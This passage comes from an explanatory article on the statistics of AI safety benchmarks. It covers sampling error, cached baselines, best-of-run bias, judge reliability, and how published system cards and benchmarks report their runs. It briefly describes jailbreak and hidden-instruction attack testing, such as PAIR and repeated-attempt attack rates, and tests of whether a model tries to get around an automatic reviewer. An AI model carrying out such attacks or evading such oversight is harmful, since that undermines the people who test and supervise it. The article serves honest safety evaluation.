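For paired or clustered results, they recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible rates and update it with the data. Their main simulations somewhat favour these methods, because the simulated true rates came from the distribution the methods assume. When the researchers changed that distribution, the Bayesian methods generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

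The normal method is less of a problem when comparing models A and B. If the two models were equally safe, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed would be 2.2% by the normal method and 3.6% by the exact test. Both are below 5%, but the exact test gives weaker evidence of a difference.

Mitra tested three methods on simulated data while developing Spark-LLM-Eval. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true average. BCa is a version of the bootstrap that corrects for bias and lopsided data.

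| Method | 50 observations | 200 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 91.2% | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| BCa bootstrap | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.1% |
| Formula based on the t-distribution | 88.7% | 92.4% | 94.2% |

These figures don't apply directly to a safety benchmark, because the simulated scores were continuous rather than safe-or-harmful verdicts. The last row may also be too pessimistic, since a standard approximation for data of this shape predicts about 94% with 50 observations. The table still supports the general point that intervals from small samples tend to be too narrow. For safe-or-harmful verdicts, Mitra's program offers Wilson intervals.

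### A stored baseline

Developers often compare each new version of a model with stored responses from an old one. This saves money, but rerunning only the new version leaves the old version's sampling error in every comparison. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is

(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/n.

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, and n is the number of prompts. Each σ² is one model's variance between responses to the same prompt (W in the formula from the first section), and each K is that model's number of fresh responses per prompt. If the old version's responses (B) come from a cache, rerunning the new version (A) increases K_A but not K_B.

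The table extends the running example's earlier comparison of two versions whose harm probabilities match on every prompt, so that ω² is zero.

| Responses per prompt, new version | Responses per prompt, baseline | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 points |
| 5 | 1 | 1.22 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.12 points |
| 3 | 3 | 0.91 points |
| 5 | 5 | 0.71 points |

Three responses from each version give a more precise comparison than one response from the old version and any number from the new. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing both models' responses per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Increasing only the new model's responses would lower it to 10.8 points.

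A stored baseline also makes repeated comparisons misleadingly consistent. Suppose the old version's single run was lucky and scored 2 points too low. Five runs of an equally safe new version will probably all look worse, because all five comparisons share that error. If the tester calculates the standard error of the difference only from the spread of the five new scores, it is about 0.50 points instead of 1.22. With that smaller standard error, the tester would find a "significant" difference between equally safe versions about 42% of the time.

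If the old version is still available, the tester can add fresh responses from it to the stored ones. Extra baseline responses are especially useful when many new versions share a baseline, because they improve every comparison. For a fixed total number of responses, the best split gives the baseline √k times as many responses per prompt as each of the k new versions, or three times as many when there are nine new versions.

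### Reporting the best run

Publishing only the lowest of five runs lowers the running example's rate by about 1.3 points on average (see the section on Mnimi), and publishing only the lowest of twenty lowers it by about 2.1 points. Ignoring ties, the lowest of five runs would also beat a single run of an equally safe competitor five times out of six.

The usual confidence interval does not correct this bias, because it is calculated as if the developer would have published the run whatever its score. Publishing the average of all five runs avoids the bias.

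Choosing the best of several trained models is different, because the models may really differ in safety. In the Canadian study's most extreme case, a developer could reasonably release the model that scored 73% instead of the one that scored 82%. But the chosen model's score is probably still partly due to luck, and it doesn't show what the training method usually produces.

The developer can remove the luck in the responses by choosing a model on one run and reporting the result of a new run. A new run on the same prompts keeps any advantage the model has on those particular prompts, so a separate set of prompts is better. Latif and colleagues kept their 200 test prompts out of training and routine validation, but acknowledge that they had used them to check earlier exploratory runs. They call for new test sets to confirm the result.

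The new run also needs fresh responses, because a response cache could return the same lucky ones.

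## What published safety results disclose about their runs

A published score doesn't show whether it is the best of five runs or whether some answers came from a cache, so readers depend on the description that comes with it. Developers usually put that description in a system card, a document about a new model's tests and safeguards. Benchmark bodies spread theirs over web pages and technical papers.

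The table compares five sets of results. The AILuminate row draws on MLCommons' *Technical Users*, which lists the available test types, and MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. The next three rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the last from the Canadian study of SORRY-Bench by Fraser and colleagues. "Not stated" means only that the item is missing from the test description. The testers may have reported it elsewhere, and may have handled it well.

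| Result | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Temperature | Tested model | Judge | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate official test | 12,000 | Not stated | Not stated | Differs by result | Private, built from several fine-tuned models | Not stated |
| OpenAI, challenging conversations | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra, no version date | Not stated | Not stated |
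| OpenAI, fixed set of jailbreaks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra, no version date | Not stated | 95%, method not stated |
| OpenAI with Gray Swan, hidden instructions | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | Not stated | GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, no version date | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fraser and colleagues, SORRY-Bench | 440 | 5 for some models | 0.7 | Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B and fine-tuned copies | Small trained model at temperature zero | Lowest to highest of five runs |

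MLCommons' list of test types and OpenAI's descriptions of these tests also give no information about response caches or access to the models' answers.

### AILuminate: a grade without a rate

Even the number of prompts can be unclear. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports more than 24,000, twice the number in the official test. That figure probably includes the 12,000 practice prompts. For a model with a 5% harmful-response rate and one response per prompt, the standard error is 0.20 points with 12,000 prompts and 0.14 with 24,000. Both are far below the 1.54 points in the running example, so repeated responses are hardly needed in a benchmark of this size.

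AILuminate publishes its result as one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. To set the grade, MLCommons counts the responses that break its guidelines and compares that count with the counts for several openly available reference models of at most 15 billion parameters. Readers can't calculate the rate of guideline-breaking responses, or an interval around it, from the grade.

A grade can also change by chance when a model's true rate is close to a grade boundary. If the boundary is 1%, a model with a true rate of 0.9% would score above it in about one official test in eight, even with 12,000 prompts and an error-free judge.

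MLCommons lets developers publish official results but not practice ones, so they cannot advertise their luckiest practice score. It says developers "can" publish an official result, which may mean they can also keep a bad one private. Readers would therefore want to know how many official tests a developer has taken.

The benchmark's technical paper, *AILuminate*, names uncertainty about the judge as a limitation, and the web page on the assessment standard describes the judge's accuracy only as "acceptable", which is too vague for readers to correct a score for the judge's errors. MLCommons has, however, published a miss rate of 16.4% and a false-alarm rate of 37.9% for its jailbreak judge. From these, a reader can calculate that a model with a true rate of 5% would get a measured rate of about 40%, and can reverse the calculation to correct a published score.

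### OpenAI: clear measures, missing counts

OpenAI discloses that its main safety scores come from test conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, and says it ran the tests without the additional safeguards used in its products.

The missing prompt and response counts matter most for small differences. In tests that combine images and text, Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on hateful content, and the card describes the decline as not statistically significant. In the running example, two versions tested with one response to each of 200 prompts would have to differ by about 3.1 points to reach significance. With five responses per prompt, 1.4 points would be enough. Without the counts, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's test ruled out a three-point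 decline or was too small to detect one.

The same problem affects scores of zero. After Astra made no attempt to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action, OpenAI cautioned that a test without failures doesn't prove the model will respect every restriction. Reporting the number of independent runs would let readers calculate how high the failure rate in that test could still be. At 95% confidence, 300 runs without a failure rule out a rate above about 1%, and 3,000 rule out a rate above about 0.1%.

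Readers can occasionally estimate a missing count from a published percentage. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. If this is a simple share rounded to two decimals, there were at least about 6,700 attempts and at least one failure.

OpenAI defines its repeated-attack measures well. In one test, an attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers, and the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Its pass rate is therefore one minus the any-of-k rate. For the attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to manipulation, the card gives an 8.5% chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts at a scenario are independent and equally likely to succeed, the single-attempt rate behind the 8.5% could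 be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. OpenAI's chart helpfully includes the results for one attempt and for ten.

For long conversations about mental health, OpenAI checks every message the model writes and reports the share that comply with its policy. This figure is easy to misread because, if 99% of messages comply and violations are independent, about 10% of conversations with ten model messages still contain a violation.

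### Old models in new tables

A system card usually compares a new model with older ones, and the choice of prompts can favour the new one. OpenAI had attacking models write its fixed set of jailbreaks and instructed them to defeat past GPT models, so it expects those older models to score badly. It took half the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in training Astra, the new model. This tests whether Astra only learned to recognise familiar attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage because they were the attackers' targets.

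The running example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two models are equally safe but fail on unrelated prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts on which the old model gave a harmful response. These prompts are all risky for the old model, so when the tester runs them again, it gives harmful responses to half of them, while the new model gives harmful responses to only 5%. If the tester reused the old model's stored responses, the old model's rate would be 100%, because the tester selected the prompts for those responses. OpenAI writes that its comparison values come from the latest versions of the older models, which implies that it generated new responses.

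With this practice, an older model's score can change from one card to the next. The provider may have updated the model, the judge or the prompts, or the change may be due to chance. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards. On a 200-prompt benchmark like the running example, two single-response runs typically differ by 1.6 points by chance. With 5,000 prompts of the same kind, the difference would be 0.3 points, so knowing the number of prompts would help a reader decide whether a 1-point change needs an explanation other than chance.

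Scores can also change between versions of the same card. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it corrected the card's results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It recorded the correction in a dated change log. Citations of scores from such a card should therefore include the date of the version used.

For models like Astra that don't accept a temperature setting, testers need to report the amount of reasoning instead. OpenAI reports it for several alignment tests, which it ran at "maximum reasoning effort", but not in its description of the tests with challenging conversations.

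### What the guidance covers

Official guidance on reporting benchmark results is new and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, which devotes one of its three parts to analysing and reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, built on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That document is for outside testers and mainly covers what models can do. It excludes tests of refusals, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't settle how to report a harmful-response rate.

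Several of its recommendations still suit a safety benchmark. Testers should use the same rubric and judge for every model they compare, and check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. If they refine the test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see whether the published run was the first or the twentieth. The network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. Replaying stored answers could satisfy a narrow reading of "reproducible" without testing the model again.

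NIST's other document, AI 800-3 by Keller and colleagues, covers statistics and advises testers to disclose the assumptions behind their analysis, including whether the score applies only to the benchmark's own questions or to all questions like them. NIST's summary of the work, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, gives an example in which a group of models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On the task that uses small tables of data, the models answered repeated questions more consistently than on the task about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more from question to question. A safety report that separates these two kinds of variation would let readers see such differences.

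Academic proposals go further on safety tests. Beyer and colleagues want reports to document technical details that many papers omit. They ran one automated jailbreak method against Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable configurations. With a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, the attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests, depending on details such as the message format and the model's numerical precision. Without a system prompt, it succeeded on 47%. If a report omits these details, an honest replication could appear to contradict it.

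Beyer and colleagues also recommend grading with more than one judge. On more than five million responses, two widely used judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. They therefore ask anyone who proposes a new attack or defence to check about 100 labels by hand. If the tester picked those 100 at random from the 1,000 responses in the running example, only about five would be harmful, and the tester would learn little about whether the judge flags responses correctly.

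Ayyagari proposes running each judge at least five times, publishing a confidence interval for how often its verdicts change, and reporting results from more than one judge. Using several judges may matter most: of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, 12 held in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 held for every judge that evaluated them. Tamba recommends that test programs show the judge's disagreement with itself next to the score, as a routine measure of how well the test is working.

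Most safety benchmarks don't need to grade every response five times. Suppose the judge in the running example has no bias but changes its verdict on 4% of responses when it regrades them. Grading each of the 1,000 responses five times instead of once would lower the standard error only from about 1.25 to 1.19 points, and would take 4,000 extra calls to the judge. Regrading one response per prompt would take 200 calls and find about 8 changed verdicts, which gives a 95% interval of 2.0% to 7.7% for the disagreement rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a consistent judge from a very inconsistent one.

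### Cost, dangerous answers and secret prompts

The number of model answers required is a serious objection to larger and repeated tests, especially for jailbreaks. Beyer and colleagues give the example of PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. It can need 60 answers from the tested model for each prompt, or 12,000 for a set of 200. They concede that a small set can be enough when an effect is large. If an attack succeeded on all 50 prompts in a set, the 95% Wilson interval would start at 93%. But they argue that small, inconsistent sets make more work for later researchers, who have to rerun every earlier method on their own selection of prompts to make comparisons.

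The objection is weaker against disclosure itself. The tester already knows the number of prompts, the settings, the dates and whether a cache was on, and can report them in a few lines. Even a rough measure of repeatability takes little extra work on a large benchmark. For a model like the running example, asking a random 1,200 of AILuminate's 12,000 prompts a second time would produce about 60 changed labels, enough to show how much the answers vary.

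Publishing the responses could be harmful because some may contain working instructions for a crime. A tester can instead publish only the verdicts, in a table with one row per prompt and one column per response. This is enough to recalculate the rate, the interval and the any-of-k rate. The tester could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each response, a short code computed from its text, to show which responses are identical without revealing them. An auditor could then ask whether the identical responses were copies or separate answers that happened to match.

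If the prompts are public, an attacker can still use a verdict table to find which requests work best. The tester can replace the prompts' names with random codes, but outsiders can then no longer compare two models prompt by prompt unless both tables use the same codes. Having a trusted auditor read everything avoids this trade-off, but the public must then rely on the auditor.

Secrecy is easier to justify for prompts, because developers who know them can train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model look safer than it is. MLCommons therefore hides its official prompts and publishes a separate practice set. Beyer and colleagues suggest introducing new held-out prompts at intervals, perhaps every three months, so that old prompts can eventually be inspected while new ones stay unseen.

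A report can state how many prompts there are, how many responses each one got and how the tester calculated the interval without revealing the prompts. Keeping the judge secret is a bigger problem for readers. It makes it harder for developers to train a model to score well with that judge, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the judge for the kind of bias towards apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found. The body that runs the benchmark could run this test and publish the result.

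### A sample statement

The following statement covers the running example. The model, judge, settings and dates are invented.

> Model X (version of 14 September 2026) had a harmful-response rate of 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 7.3%. The interval groups responses by prompt and treats the prompts as a sample of similar requests. Testers sent 200 English requests for harmful help to the developer's own service five times each on 2 and 3 November 2026, at temperature 0.7, with no system prompt and a limit of 2,000 tokens. Response caches were off, and the model generated all 1,000 responses separately. No response was empty or blocked. Of the 200 prompts, 181 drew no harmful response, 3 drew one, 6 drew two, 6 drew three, 3 drew four and 1 drew five. Judge Y (version of 1 August 2026, temperature zero, published rubric) graded each response once, then regraded the first response to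 every prompt with its cache off and changed no labels. Two people read all 50 responses labelled harmful, plus 150 labelled safe that each came from a different prompt, and found no labelling errors. The testers fixed the prompts, settings and rubric in advance and made no other full run. The verdicts are public, and auditors can request the responses.

| Item | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
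| Model version and dates | Whether the result applies to the version now in use |
| Kind of prompts | Whether the requests resemble the risks the reader cares about |
| Temperature, system prompt, length limit and service | Whether the test matches the product, and how to repeat it |
| Empty and blocked responses | Whether technical faults made the model look safer |
| Judge's version and rubric | Whether another laboratory's score is comparable |
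| No other full run | Whether the testers could have picked the best of several scores |
| Public verdicts | How the model compares with another on the same prompts |

The counts of harmful responses per prompt fit in one sentence, and a reader can use them to recalculate the confidence interval. The share of responses that were harmful has a standard deviation of 0.169 across the 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of 1.19 points, close to the 1.17 expected for this benchmark. A reader could also tell from the counts if the testers had wrongly treated the 1,000 responses as independent. The counts also give the any-of-5 rate, the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in five, which is 19 in 200, or 9.5%.

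The same counts support the statement about caching. Of the 19 prompts that drew any harmful response, 18 also drew safe ones, so the five responses to each of those 18 prompts can't all be copies of one response. A cache could still have supplied some of the repeats, so readers need the testers' statement or logs to know that the caches were off.

Regrading 200 responses changed no labels, which puts the judge's rate of disagreement with itself below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The human check covers errors that the judge would repeat every time. It found no mistakes among 150 responses labelled safe, but with a sample of that size, up to 2% of the responses labelled safe could still be harmful. That would be 19 of the 950, enough to raise the harmful-response rate from 5.0% to 6.9%. The published interval doesn't account for this possibility, so a reader who needs a firmer upper limit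 should ask for more human checks of the "safe" labels before a sixth run.
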